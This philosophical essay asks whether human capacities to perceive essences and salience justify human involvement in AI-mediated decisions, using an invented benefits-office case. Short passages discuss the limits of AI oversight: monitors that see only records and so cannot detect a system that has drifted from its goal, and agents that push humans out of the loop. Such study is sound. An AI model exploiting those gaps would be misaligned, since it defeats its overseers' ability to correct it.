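# Distinctively human capacities as a reason to keep human judgement in AI-mediated decisions

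## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to justify human involvement?

An AI-mediated decision is a decision about a person or a situation in which software carries out at least one step. Governments and firms now make many decisions this way, including who gets a welfare payment, a job interview or a loan. The capacity argument is the common view that a person should take part in such decisions because people have abilities the software lacks, such as the ability to grasp what a situation really is, feel how serious it is and notice which of its features matter.

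An invented case makes the argument easier to test. A benefits office runs a program that scores each claimant from 0 to 100 on how likely she is to miss her next appointment. The score is based on her attendance record and a few other facts in her file. Staff can respond to a high score with a reminder, an offer to talk by phone, or a review that may stop her payments. One claimant scores 85. She has missed three appointments in two months because her child is in hospital, but her file has no field for recording this.

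The score may well be right, since she will probably miss the next appointment too. But the office must still decide what to do, and few people who knew about the child would choose a review.

### A religious version and a secular one

Pope Leo XIV gave a religious version of this view in May 2026, in his first encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraph 99, he grants that AI systems often outdo people in speed and computing power, but says they have no experiences, body, joy, pain or conscience. He writes that they do not "grasp the ultimate meaning of situations" and lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow wise. He adds that they can simulate empathy without understanding what they produce. On this view, the program in the benefits office does not know what it is like to sit beside a sick child, so it cannot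 understand why that might lead someone to miss three appointments.

Leo means this to hold for every possible system. He writes that "no computational system, however sophisticated" can create a loving heart or a conscience that tells good from evil (reprinted on Spirituality & Practice's *Magnifica Humanitas* page). Some who welcomed the letter don't accept so firm a line. Su (2026), in *The Pope’s Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, reports that Yuval Levin found the encyclical's definition of AI too narrow and dismissive to account for what the technology may do. She also reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who took part in the presentation at the Vatican, said that functional equivalents of human emotions are turning up inside advanced models. A functional equivalent is a state that plays the same role as an emotion, whether or not the model feels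 anything. Olah's remark gives a reason to doubt the step from "the system feels nothing" to "the system will decide badly", but it doesn't refute Leo, because a functional equivalent of grief need not be grief.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) makes a version of the claim that doesn't rely on theology. Wood and Rebera write mainly about military systems whose inner workings nobody can trace, but they think the argument applies to other fields too. They claim that "humans are capable of appreciating, understanding, and responding to situations in ways machines cannot", and that nobody could write these capacities out as rules. They also make the more modest claim that people can pick out what matters in a situation, or can learn to, whether or not machines can. This is easier to believe, but it gives much less reason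 to keep humans involved. If the program could notice the hospital as well as a caseworker could, her ability to notice it would give the office no reason to involve her in the decision.

### Five premises

For the capacity argument to justify a person's place in a particular decision, five things have to be true.

1. People have the ability.
2. The tool lacks it.
3. The ability bears on this decision.
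4. The person who stands at this point in the process will in fact use it.
5. No better way of securing the benefit exists.

Leo's paragraph and the sentence from Wood and Rebera concern the first two. The other three depend on how a particular office works, so no account of human nature can settle them. The argument fails if any of the five is false, as the benefits office example shows.

Suppose the caseworker doesn't have the ability. She reads "three missed appointments", thinks "unreliable", and would have thought so without the score. Involving her then adds a salary and a delay without improving the decision. Wood and Rebera allow for such cases. They treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and overload can deplete, and they say that people without the self-knowledge and honesty to gauge their own limits perhaps should not deploy opaque systems at all. So the premise is only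 that some people have the ability some of the time, and a benefits office, which can hire only from those who apply, may not get them.

It is harder to establish that the tool lacks the ability, because a missing ability is easily confused with a missing fact. The program missed the hospital because nobody told it, and nobody told the caseworker either. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a small, similar result about software that monitors other software. If two runs of a system leave exactly the same record, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the record cannot judge both runs correctly, because the same input produces the same output. Their example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so checking it requires searching the literature.

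Two claimants can have identical files even though one has a child in hospital and the other has simply stopped bothering. A caseworker who reads only the file can't tell them apart any better than the program can. She can phone them to find out more, but the office could also give software ways to get information, such as a form with a space for the reason or a language model that reads incoming letters. If such a system detected that the child was in hospital and gave that fact proper weight, the premise would be false for this office, even though the system felt nothing.

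One of Wood and Rebera's examples has the same weakness. Security staff use an object-recognition system that flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a human averts a tragedy by checking the footage and seeing no weapon. A better system would also have detected no weapon, so the example shows a fault in one product, and the claim about machines in general needs other support.

The ability also has to bear on the decision at hand. If the office uses the scores only to choose who gets a reminder by text message, the hospital hardly matters, because the worst outcome is a text that the claimant didn't need. If the same score feeds into a review that can stop a family's income, the hospital becomes the most important fact in the case, even though the caseworker's ability hasn't changed. Li and colleagues place jobs such as checking a proof or reconciling financial settlements in a class where software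 can test every output against a specification, so the need for checks during operation can shrink towards zero, though people still have to get the specification right.

A person who has the relevant capacity may still not use it. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, cautions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes. Operators may hesitate to override the tool's recommendation because they fear the consequences if the tool later proves right. They may also lack the power to act. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

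Wagner et al. (2025) ask which options and data the person in such a process gets, and how much time and liability. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a stricter test, on which an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The caseworker would need a button that stops the review, some way of finding out about the hospital, and enough attention left late in the day, and she would have to want to get the case right more than she wants to clear the queue. An office can easily supply one or two of these and call the result oversight. Only evidence can show how often people in her position catch such errors.

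Even if all of that is true, the office might still do better some other way. It could ask on the appointment letter whether anything prevents the claimant from coming, or adopt a rule that a child's stay in hospital excuses absence. The EDPS describes a welfare system that detects cases outside its criteria, such as conflicting income records or undocumented hardship, and passes them to an operator. But it also warns that a system may register high uncertainty without handing the case over. Wood and Rebera consider giving the oversight to a second machine, which doesn't get tired or distracted, and accept that this may sometimes be appropriate. Most of these alternatives still need people to write the question, draft the rule or take the difficult cases, but none of them needs a person to read every file, which is what the capacity argument seemed to recommend.

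### Three grounds for taking part

The capacity argument is one of several reasons for keeping people in a decision, and the others do not depend on it. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) sort the reasons into three grounds and ask whether each would still hold if AI improved.

One ground for involving people, which Fourati and colleagues call technical or complementarity, is that people contribute something the system lacks. In their example, an AI system proposes promising recipes and people taste the results. The capacity argument rests on this ground, the one they trust least over the long run, because one kind of mind may come to reproduce what was useful in another or get an equally good result by a different route. The ground lasts only as long as the systems have some limitation or differ from us in some helpful way. Leo would say they always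 will, because no machine can have a conscience. But complementarity is a claim about getting better answers, and a machine without a conscience might still reach the right answer about the claimant.

The ground they call normative or developmental is that taking part is valuable in itself, or for what it does to the person who takes part. A doctor authorises a treatment because she is responsible for it, and a student works through a proof to become able to do proofs. Better software doesn't weaken this ground as long as people still care about participation. The claimant may want somebody to answer for the loss of her income, and a caseworker who never judges a case will not learn how to. Wood and Rebera argue similarly that machines can replace people where reliable completion of a task is at stake, but never where responsibility is. Li and colleagues argue that, for systems meant to serve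 human purposes, people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the goals, even when software does the routine checking. This ground can hold even if the human signature does nothing to improve the decision, so it doesn't support the claim that people see more.

Fourati and colleagues call the remaining ground emergence, and they consider it the most important. Sometimes nobody knows in advance what would count as success, and the standard takes shape only as people react to proposals. For example, someone asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop, looks at a few attempts, and realises that she wants a warm neighbourhood café. In ordinary optimisation the target, $G_0$, is fixed at the start and the program scores every draft against it. In emergence the target can change after each round. Fourati and colleagues write this as $G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(H_t)$, where $H_t$ is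 the history of proposals and reactions up to round $t$ and $\Phi_G$ is whatever process turns that history into a new target. In the mildest cases the exchange reveals an aim that the person already had but couldn't put into words. In others it makes a vague aim more exact, and in the strongest it replaces the aim.

One objection is that a good enough system could predict the café and draw it straight away. Fourati and colleagues reply that she might reject the picture, because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have led her to want it. If the system then persuades her with a well-chosen explanation, the explanation has formed her aim, and her participation has shrunk to a single exchange but not disappeared. That seems right, but the human part could be little more than agreeing with a persuasive machine.

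Part of the conclusion also comes from their decision to limit the theory to targets that rest on a human participant's own evaluations. They have no data yet. They list signs to look for, such as people who start with similar aims and end up with different ones after seeing different proposals, but they concede that no single sign would establish emergence.

This could happen in a benefits office. Managers might start out wanting fewer missed appointments, then hear about the mother at the hospital and decide that their aim is, and perhaps always was, for claimants to stay in touch with the help they need. That changes what counts as success, and the change depends on people taking part. But it happens when managers review the scheme. Little of this happens when a caseworker opens her fortieth file of the day, and Fourati and colleagues agree that automation can take over routine work once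 a target has settled. Emergence would therefore remain a reason to involve people even if AI systems became far more capable, but it is a reason to involve them in reviewing the scheme, not in deciding individual cases as the capacity argument proposes.

### Where the person stands

People who design these processes mostly distinguish two positions. With a human in the loop, the process cannot reach a decision without a person's contribution, so the letter that opens the review waits until the caseworker approves it. With a human on the loop, the system decides by default and a person can stop or change the result, so the letter goes out on Friday unless the caseworker pulls it. If she does nothing because she is ill or swamped, the claimant's payments are left alone in the first case, but the review begins in the second. (If the letter authorised a payment, the claimant would be better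 off with a human on the loop.) *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third position, over the loop, for people who set the objectives and look at overall performance. The managers who changed their minds about missed appointments were in this position.

A person in or on the loop may still be unable to intervene when needed. Wood and Rebera note that she may not understand the system, may be unable to watch every step, or may face events that move too fast, as in high-frequency trading. She may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Intervention is harder still with AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats human approval of each action as ruled out by the design of such systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises an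 old worry from automation research, that the more capable a system is, the harder it becomes for a person to intervene reliably. Automation leaves her the rare, difficult cases without the practice that would have prepared her for them. Progress in AI therefore threatens the capacity argument in two ways, since the tool may acquire the ability and the person's own ability may weaken.

Saying that somebody is "in the loop" also leaves out which part of the process she handles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual division into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. It was offered as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In the benefits office, software gathers the attendance record and turns it into a score. A person or a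 program then chooses between a reminder, a phone call and a review, and the office sends the letter or stops the money. An office can automate one stage almost completely and leave another to its staff. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a caseworker who receives a score has a different job from one who reads the file.

Most discussion of human oversight places the person at the third stage, where someone selects the decision. But as the EDPS points out, even a system that only makes recommendations has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them before anyone sees its output. A caseworker may have a veto, plenty of time and practical wisdom, but if the office never asked claimants why they missed appointments, she will see only a score of 85 and the dates of three missed appointments.

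## What does it mean to perceive the essence of a thing, or what matters in a situation?

Suppose the office improves its forms, and the caseworker now receives a letter from the hospital along with the score of 85. According to the capacity argument, she will see something in this letter that the program would miss. "See" can mean two things here. She may grasp what a thing is, for example that stopping a claimant's money over a missed appointment is a punishment. Philosophers would say she grasps its essence, which is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as opposed to features it merely happens to have. Or she may notice that, of everything in this claimant's file, the letter is the fact that should decide the case. She then notices the letter's salience, which means that it matters to what the office should do.

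People who defend a human role in decisions often treat these two abilities as one. Leo XIV's phrase "ultimate meaning of situations" could refer to either. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI and human intelligence, praises both in a single paragraph, citing an artisan who discerns in raw matter a form that others can't recognise and a friend who knows the right word to say. The artisan sees what a thing is or could become, while the friend sees what one person needs at one moment. Someone could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

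### Grasping what a thing is

The classic account of grasping essences is Aristotle's theory of nous, which W. D. Ross translates as "intuitive reason". Aristotle arrives at it by elimination in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thinks that knowing something scientifically means being able to demonstrate it, and that every demonstration has a starting point. A geometer can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but only if she already knows what a triangle is. She can't prove her starting points in the same way, so some other state of mind must grasp them. Aristotle rules out art and practical wisdom (the trained ability to see what a situation requires and to act on it) because they deal with things that could be otherwise. He also rules out philosophic wisdom, because it includes demonstrations of its own, and concludes that nous grasps the starting points.

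This argument gives a reason to think some such state exists, but it doesn't explain how the state works or how to tell who has it. Aristotle adds that we reach starting points by induction, working up from examples. He also lists nous among the states in which we are never deceived, so "nous" is a success word, like "know". If someone turns out to be wrong about what a triangle is, she didn't have nous, however clear it seemed to her. In geometry such a mistake does little harm, because other people can check her proofs.

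Thomas Aquinas adopted the theory in the thirteenth century, and the Vatican takes its vocabulary from him. Intellectus is the intuitive grasp of a truth, which comes before argument and supports it. Ratio is the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. In *Whether the reason is distinct from the intellect*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas compares reasoning to movement and understanding to rest. He says that angels grasp a truth directly, while human beings reach it by moving from one thing they understand to another, then return to their first principles to check what they have found.

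Aquinas holds that reason (ratio) and intellect (intellectus) are one power in human beings, just as the nature that carries a thing to its place also lets it rest there. His view therefore doesn't support giving ratio to software and leaving intellectus to people. The Vatican comes close to that division when it describes AI as confined to a "logical-mathematical framework". For Aquinas, nobody can reason without understanding something to reason from, so a follower of his shouldn't say that the program reasons well and merely lacks insight. She could say that it doesn't reason at all and only produces the results that reasoning would. That seems to be the Vatican's position, since it holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. If she grants that the program really reasons, though, she will find it hard to deny that it has some grasp of its starting points.

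Edmund Husserl gives a procedure for finding a thing's essence, which Aristotle and Aquinas do not do in these passages. Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. His method, called eidetic variation, is described in *Experience and Judgment*, published posthumously in 1939. One starts with any example of a thing, real or imagined, then freely changes one feature after another in imagination and notes when it stops being an example of that thing. The essence is whatever stays the same in all the variants that are still examples of it.

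Take a promise. Ana tells Ben, "I promise to drive you to the airport on Tuesday."

| Change to the example | Is it still a promise? | What the change brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana promises to return a book instead | Yes | The content can vary |
| She nods when Ben asks her to promise | Yes | Spoken words are unnecessary |
| She has no intention of going | Yes, an insincere one | She need not mean to keep it |
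| She forgets, and Ben misses his flight | Yes, a broken one | She need not keep it |
| She says "I'll probably drive you, but don't count on it" | No, a forecast | She has to bind herself |
| She says the words in an empty room | No, at most a resolution | The words have to reach someone |
| Ben says "don't bother", and she remains bound | No, closer to a vow | Ben must be able to release her |

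After these changes, a promise looks like an act by which one person binds herself to another, who can release her. Husserl asks only that the series of variants be open, so that the person doing the exercise sees she could continue it in the same way. She doesn't have to go through every possible variant, which nobody could do.

The method sometimes gets stuck. Ana might promise a dying friend to look after his dog. Once he is dead he can't release her, yet most people would still call it a promise. Either the last row of the table is wrong or deathbed promises are special, and imagining more cases may not settle which. A person who grew up where promises count only in front of witnesses would also add a row to the table, and it would seem as obvious to her as the others. Husserl wants the variation to be free of such habits, but people may be unable to tell the limits of their imagination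 from the limits of what is possible.

The method can still be useful in a benefits office. Managers might call stopping a claimant's payments a "review outcome". If the payments stop because she has found a job, or because a bank made an error, nobody has punished her. But if they stop because she missed appointments and the office holds this against her, it is a punishment, whatever the managers call it. Since punishment is a response to a fault, the office can't justify it without asking whether she was at fault.

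### Noticing which fact counts

An official might have all the right definitions and a full file. The file records that the claimant's child is in hospital, that she lives forty minutes away by bus, that she argued with a receptionist last spring and that she recently changed her address. The official knows what a punishment is, so he knows to look for facts that bear on fault, but the file doesn't mark which ones do. The bus ride wouldn't excuse most claimants, but it may excuse a mother who has an hour free between doctors' visits. The hospital stay would be irrelevant if it had ended before the first missed appointment. The official has to see which facts matter in this case, and learning more about punishment in general won't help him do that.

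Aristotle makes a similar point about diet. A man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, won't make anybody healthy. A man who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. This is why experienced people are sometimes more practical than people with knowledge. Aristotle thinks it's also why there are good young mathematicians but no young people with practical wisdom. He mentions the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew remarkable and difficult things but were commonly thought not to know what was good for them.

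Aristotle's explanation is that an experienced person perceives which fact matters. In Book II, chapter 9, he observes that anybody can get angry, but that it is hard to get angry with the right person, at the right time and to the right degree. He says reasoning can't easily determine how far someone may stray before she deserves blame, because this depends on particular facts and the decision rests with perception. In Book VI he adds that he means something like seeing that the figure in front of us is a triangle, not the perception of colours or sounds. Two people may look at the same three lines and only one of them see that they form a triangle.

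Aristotle's vocabulary is partly to blame for the confusion between the two abilities. In chapter 8 of Book VI he contrasts practical wisdom with nous, because nous grasps starting points for which nobody can give a reason, while practical wisdom is about the particular thing to do. But in chapter 11 he says that nous works in both directions, and that perceiving the particular fact is nous as well. Aquinas sorts this out in another article of the *Summa*, *Whether understanding is a part of prudence*. Practical reasoning, he says, needs a "twofold understanding", one of universal principles, such as that one should do evil to no man, and one of the particular case. Each supplies a premise. In the benefits office the reasoning might go like this:

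- The office should not punish people for absences they could not reasonably avoid.
- This claimant could not reasonably avoid these absences.
- So the office should not punish her.

A manager can work out the general principle once, for every claimant, by thinking hard about what punishment is, but that won't give her the premise about this claimant. A stern official might accept every fact in the hospital's letter and still reply that the buses were running and the child was asleep. He doesn't see a sleeping child in a hospital bed as a reason to stay, even though he has all the information and understands what punishment is.

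The capacity argument gives the office a reason to have a person look at each file only if people contribute an ability to notice what matters in it. If they contributed only a grasp of essences, the office could consult them when it wrote its rules and then mostly do without them, at least until a new kind of case turned up.

The American philosopher Lawrence Blum described several failures to notice in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991). In one invented case, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. John sees her and the bags, but her discomfort doesn't register with him. Joan notices it straight away. In another, a white man called Tim is relieved when a taxi stops for him, and it doesn't strike him that the driver has just passed a black woman and her child who were also waiting.

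Blum's case of Theresa and Julio is the closest to a benefits office. Theresa manages Julio, who has developed a painful leg condition that their firm has a legal duty to accommodate. She knows about the condition and the duty, but she can't take his pain seriously, so she offers him less than he needs. Better rules would help her only a little, since she already has a rule and misjudges what it requires in Julio's case. Blum also argues that moral perception isn't a single faculty. Someone may be quick to notice physical discomfort and slow to notice an injustice. If Blum is right, an office can't hire "people with judgement" and assume they will notice everything that matters.

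Blum's characters mostly fail to see what matters at first glance. Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, was more interested in what a person can do about a bad first impression. In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964) she imagines a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, common, noisy and tiresomely childish. She is too well-mannered to let this show and behaves perfectly throughout. Then M admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Over time she comes to see D as simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish.

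Murdoch sets up the case so that nothing changes except how M sees D. M's behaviour stays the same, and D may have emigrated or died, so M needn't have learned anything new about her. Yet M has done something, and Murdoch thinks it was morally good. She calls it attention, meaning looking at a particular person justly and lovingly, and takes the word from the French philosopher Simone Weil.

M may have become kinder without becoming more accurate. Murdoch accepts that a woman in M's position might be deceiving herself, and asks us to consider a case in which she isn't. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that such a change is possible, but a caseworker can't use the example to judge whether her own second look is more accurate than her first. If she learns to see every absent claimant as overwhelmed, she will be wrong about the ones who couldn't be bothered. M also had plenty of time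 to think about one person, which a caseworker rarely has.

### The soldier holding up his trousers

A story from the Spanish Civil War shows how the two abilities can work together. Orwell (1943), in *Looking back on the Spanish war*, remembers going out before dawn to shoot at Fascist soldiers near Huesca. At daylight he was still in a ditch about a hundred yards from the enemy trench. When Republican aeroplanes came over, a half-dressed man jumped out of the trench and ran along the top of it in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire. He writes that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

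The man Orwell saw was an enemy soldier, probably carrying a message to an officer, and he was also a human being. Orwell surely knew both of these things when he set out that morning, but knowing that enemies are human beings had not stopped him from picking up his rifle. That knowledge affected what he did only when he saw the man's trousers, although trousers are not part of any definition of a human being. So it took both his understanding of what a man is and his attention to a detail to change which of two true descriptions he acted on.

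Orwell does not claim much for the incident. He says he held his fire only "partly" because of the trousers. He admits he was also a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his trench while the enemy watched the planes. He adds that the incident demonstrates "nothing very much", because this kind of thing happens all the time in all wars.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), under the heading of naked soldiers. In one, the poet Robert Graves sees a German bathing behind the lines. Graves dislikes the idea of shooting a naked man, so he hands the rifle to his sergeant, who kills the German. In another, the Italian officer Emilio Lussu has an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lights a cigarette. Lussu finds he can't shoot and offers the rifle to his corporal, who won't shoot either.

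Walzer points out that the laws of war permitted all of these killings. The stories therefore don't show that the men who held their fire were right, and the messenger Orwell spared may have been carrying an order that got other people killed. Graves noticed what Orwell noticed, but it changed only who pulled the trigger. A caseworker who feels uneasy about a review and passes the file to a colleague does much the same.

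Wood and Rebera use the naked soldier cases to argue that a targeting system could correctly identify a legitimate target and still miss facts that bear on whether anyone should attack it. They leave open whether killing such soldiers is permissible. They also point out that something that matters can stop a person even when she isn't looking for it. Orwell was stopped while looking for someone to shoot. Similarly, a caseworker checking dates may be stopped by the name of a children's ward at the top of a letter. It would be hard to get this benefit from a checklist, because its author must already know what to look for. But the stories are a poor guide to how often this happens. Walzer's examples come from soldiers who were struck by what they saw and wrote about it, and nobody knows how many others saw a man in his bath and fired without hesitating.

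### When prejudice feels like seeing

The main objection to relying on this kind of perception is that prejudice feels the same from the inside. Orwell's next story in the same essay shows this. While he was still in barracks in Barcelona, somebody stole a bundle of cigars from his bunk, and he reported it. The officer "instantly" decided that the thief was a ragged, dark-skinned boy from the back streets, and made him strip so that his clothes could be searched. The boy had stolen nothing. Orwell admits that for a few minutes he too half believed the boy was guilty. The officer saw a thief as directly as Orwell had seen a "fellow-creature", without reasoning his way to it.

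Susanna Siegel's *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2012) explains why this is a problem for perception as a source of knowledge. Siegel describes Jill, who believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes his expression as proof that she was right. We normally think that how things look gives us some reason to believe they are that way. But Jill's belief produced the look, so if the look can support the belief, the belief has in effect supported itself. A fear could do the same. Siegel concludes that an experience with this kind of history can lose some of its power to justify what we believe, even if the person can't detect anything wrong.

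In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), Siegel discusses experiments in which the psychologist Keith Payne briefly showed people a black or a white face and then a picture of a gun or a hand tool. When they had to answer very quickly, they mistook tools for guns more often after a black face. Psychologists disagree about whether such results show a change in what people see or only in how they judge it. In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argue that most of the supposed evidence for effects on vision itself has other explanations. The objection to the capacity argument holds either way, because a caseworker mostly reads files, and what matters is how a case strikes her. If she already thinks that people on benefits are lazy, three missed appointments will strike her as laziness, and each such file will seem to confirm her belief.

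Aristotle's partial reply is that wickedness deceives us about the starting points of action, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. On this view, the officer didn't perceive anything, and his mistake doesn't count against practical wisdom. This saves the theory by making "perceive", like "nous", a success word, one that applies only to correct impressions. It is then trivially true that people who perceive what matters get it right, but the benefits office still can't tell which of its staff those people are. If any strong impression counts as perception instead, then so does the officer's mistaken impression of a thief. To justify a person's place in the process, the office needs some reason to think that the impressions of the people it employs are mostly sound.

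A better reply, which Aristotle begins to develop, is that people can train, compare and correct their perceptions. He thinks we should listen to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, because experience has taught them to see correctly. In Book II he advises us to find out which errors we are prone to and then pull hard in the opposite direction, like people straightening a bent stick. M does something similar when she admits to being jealous before she looks again. Wood and Rebera likewise say that people acquire virtue by practising the right responses and feelings until these become habits. On this view, the skill of perceiving includes what a person does with her first impression.

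Comparing reactions helps when people don't share the same blind spot. Lussu's corporal reacted to the same Austrian in the same way, which is at least weak evidence that Lussu's reaction wasn't peculiar to him. But Orwell also half agreed with the officer about the boy. Two caseworkers with the same training and the same idea of a typical claimant may agree for bad reasons, so it would be more useful to ask someone likely to disagree, such as the claimant herself.

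Correction is easiest when there is a fact to find. The search showed that the officer was wrong about the boy, but it also humiliated the boy, and Orwell couldn't make that up to him. A phone call to the ward would show whether the child is there. It wouldn't show whether the child's illness excuses three absences, but a caseworker could test her impression of that by borrowing Husserl's technique and imagining the case with one feature changed at a time. Would the absences look different if the claimant were a father, or had a different accent, or hadn't argued with the receptionist? If the case looks worse to her when only the accent changes, the accent was affecting her judgement and she should look again. She may misjudge how she would have reacted, but the test can catch errors that she would miss by just rereading the file more carefully.

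Learning to perceive what matters takes time and feedback. Experience trains people's perception only if they find out when they were wrong, and a caseworker who stops a family's payments may never hear what happened next. After twenty years she might have a trained eye or only a settled prejudice, and she would be equally confident either way. So the reply succeeds, but it changes what the capacity argument can claim. People don't have trustworthy perception just by being human. They develop it through practice and criticism, and engineers can put software through a good deal of both.

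## Is there a reason why a tool could not notice what matters?

Anyone who thinks that software could never learn to notice what matters, however much practice it gets, has to explain why. Philosophers have mainly given three reasons: that nobody can write this ability down as rules, that only a living creature with a body can tell what is relevant, and that nothing matters to a computer. If any of these is right, the second premise of the capacity argument (that the tool lacks the ability) would hold for a whole class of software, not just the scoring program in the benefits office.

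### Nobody can write it down as rules

The best-known argument that moral judgement is uncodifiable, meaning that nobody could write it out in full as a set of rules, comes from the philosopher John McDowell. *Virtue and Reason* (1979) starts with a kind person, who can be relied on to act kindly when the situation calls for it. Being gentle with everyone's feelings isn't enough for this, because sometimes somebody else's right matters most. A caseworker who lets a tearful man jump the queue may be wronging the woman who has waited since nine. So a kind person has to be sensitive to both feelings and rights, and see which should decide the case.

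McDowell calls this the "perception of saliences" and doubts that a rulebook could replace it. He thinks that however carefully someone drafts her rules, a case will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes her as wrong. Suppose the office adopts a rule excusing claimants who miss an appointment because their child is in hospital. Then a claimant misses hers because the niece she is bringing up is in hospital, so the managers add "or other dependant". Next a father cites his daughter's illness, although he lives two hundred miles away and hasn't seen her for years. The managers can patch the rule each time, but only after somebody sees that it gives the wrong result, which they can't work out from the rule itself.

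McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that, without a rule, the kind person isn't being consistent and is just reacting to each case as it comes. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and carries on correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The teacher could give him a second rule for applying the first, but he might interpret that one oddly too.

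McDowell shares our confidence that someone who has been adding 2 will go on doing so. But he thinks this confidence can't rest on a rule operating mechanically in the person's head, because the same evidence always fits some other rule too. He thinks it rests on what people share, such as a sense of what is similar to what, or of what counts as a rebuke. If even adding 2 depends on a shared sense of similarity, then people can be consistently kind without following a formula.

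This removes an objection to the claim that morality is uncodifiable, but it doesn't prove the claim. To support it, McDowell mostly relies on how implausible it seems that a code could capture any adult's moral outlook. Rules may cover more than he suggests. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross held that a short list of duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, covers most of what counts, and that rules fail only when these duties conflict. If he is right, people need judgement less often than McDowell suggests, but they still need it to weigh conflicting duties in hard cases.

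To reach a conclusion about machines, the argument needs another premise:

1. Nobody can write out as rules everything that matters in every case.
2. A machine can do only what somebody has written out for it as rules.
3. So no machine can notice everything that matters.

McDowell defends only the first premise. Wood and Rebera try to connect it to machines in a bracketed remark. They say that if the human abilities they have in mind were codifiable, people could code them into the system or into whatever supervises it, and "likely would". But they are inferring that the abilities are uncodifiable from the supposed fact that no machine has them, so their argument can't also be a reason to believe that machines lack them. The inference is also weak, since people leave plenty of codifiable things uncoded. For example, nobody added a box for hospital stays to the office's form, though anyone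 could have done it in an afternoon.

The second premise was a fair description of most software in 1979, but it is false of systems that learn from examples. Suppose engineers want a program that sorts claimants' letters. They collect 50,000 old letters, with experienced caseworkers' decisions on each, and set up a network of millions of adjustable numbers, initially random. The network produces an answer for a letter, and the training procedure compares it with the caseworker's decision and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the network's answers mostly match the caseworkers' decisions. Nobody has written a rule about hospitals, and an engineer who looked for one in the network would find only numbers.

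Machine learning lets the opaque systems that Wood and Rebera write about determine part of their own programs. If such a system can do things that its makers can't spell out, our inability to spell out how we notice what matters is no reason to think that a system couldn't notice it too.

McDowell's account of moral teaching also gives no reason why a tool could not notice what matters. He says a pupil is shown what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then goes on to new cases without further advice. The letter-sorting program needs far more examples, but it also goes on to new cases without being given a formula.

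A defender can reply, correctly, that a trained network is still a very long set of rules, because the computer multiplies and adds the numbers exactly as instructed. But then "uncodifiable" has to mean that no computation could produce the right answers, and McDowell gives no argument for that. He even allows that some physiological mechanism might give us good scientific grounds for expecting a person not to go wrong as the pupil did.

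The defender has a better argument in the earlier example of the pupil who wrote 1004. McDowell says that a few examples are enough only against a background of "common human nature and shared forms of life". Software doesn't have this background, so it might match the caseworkers' decisions on all 50,000 letters and then treat the next one in a way they would all find absurd. For example, it may have learned that headed notepaper excuses an absence, because most of the excused claimants had sent letters from hospitals. It would then rule against a claimant who sent a handwritten note.

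Engineers know this danger well. It gives us reason to expect mistakes in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that software must make them. Language models train on an enormous amount of human writing, so they have also picked up at least the written traces of our forms of life. Only tests can show how much this helps them notice what matters.

### Only a living body can tell what is relevant

The argument about relevance grew out of a technical problem called the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into in 1969 while trying to describe actions in formal logic. If a program records that a claimant has moved house, logic alone doesn't allow it to conclude that her date of birth hasn't changed. Somebody has to state this, along with every other fact that the move doesn't affect. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, that could take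 nearly 100,000 statements, almost all of them recording that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Logicians have largely dealt with the problem by using rules that let a fact stand unless something changes it.

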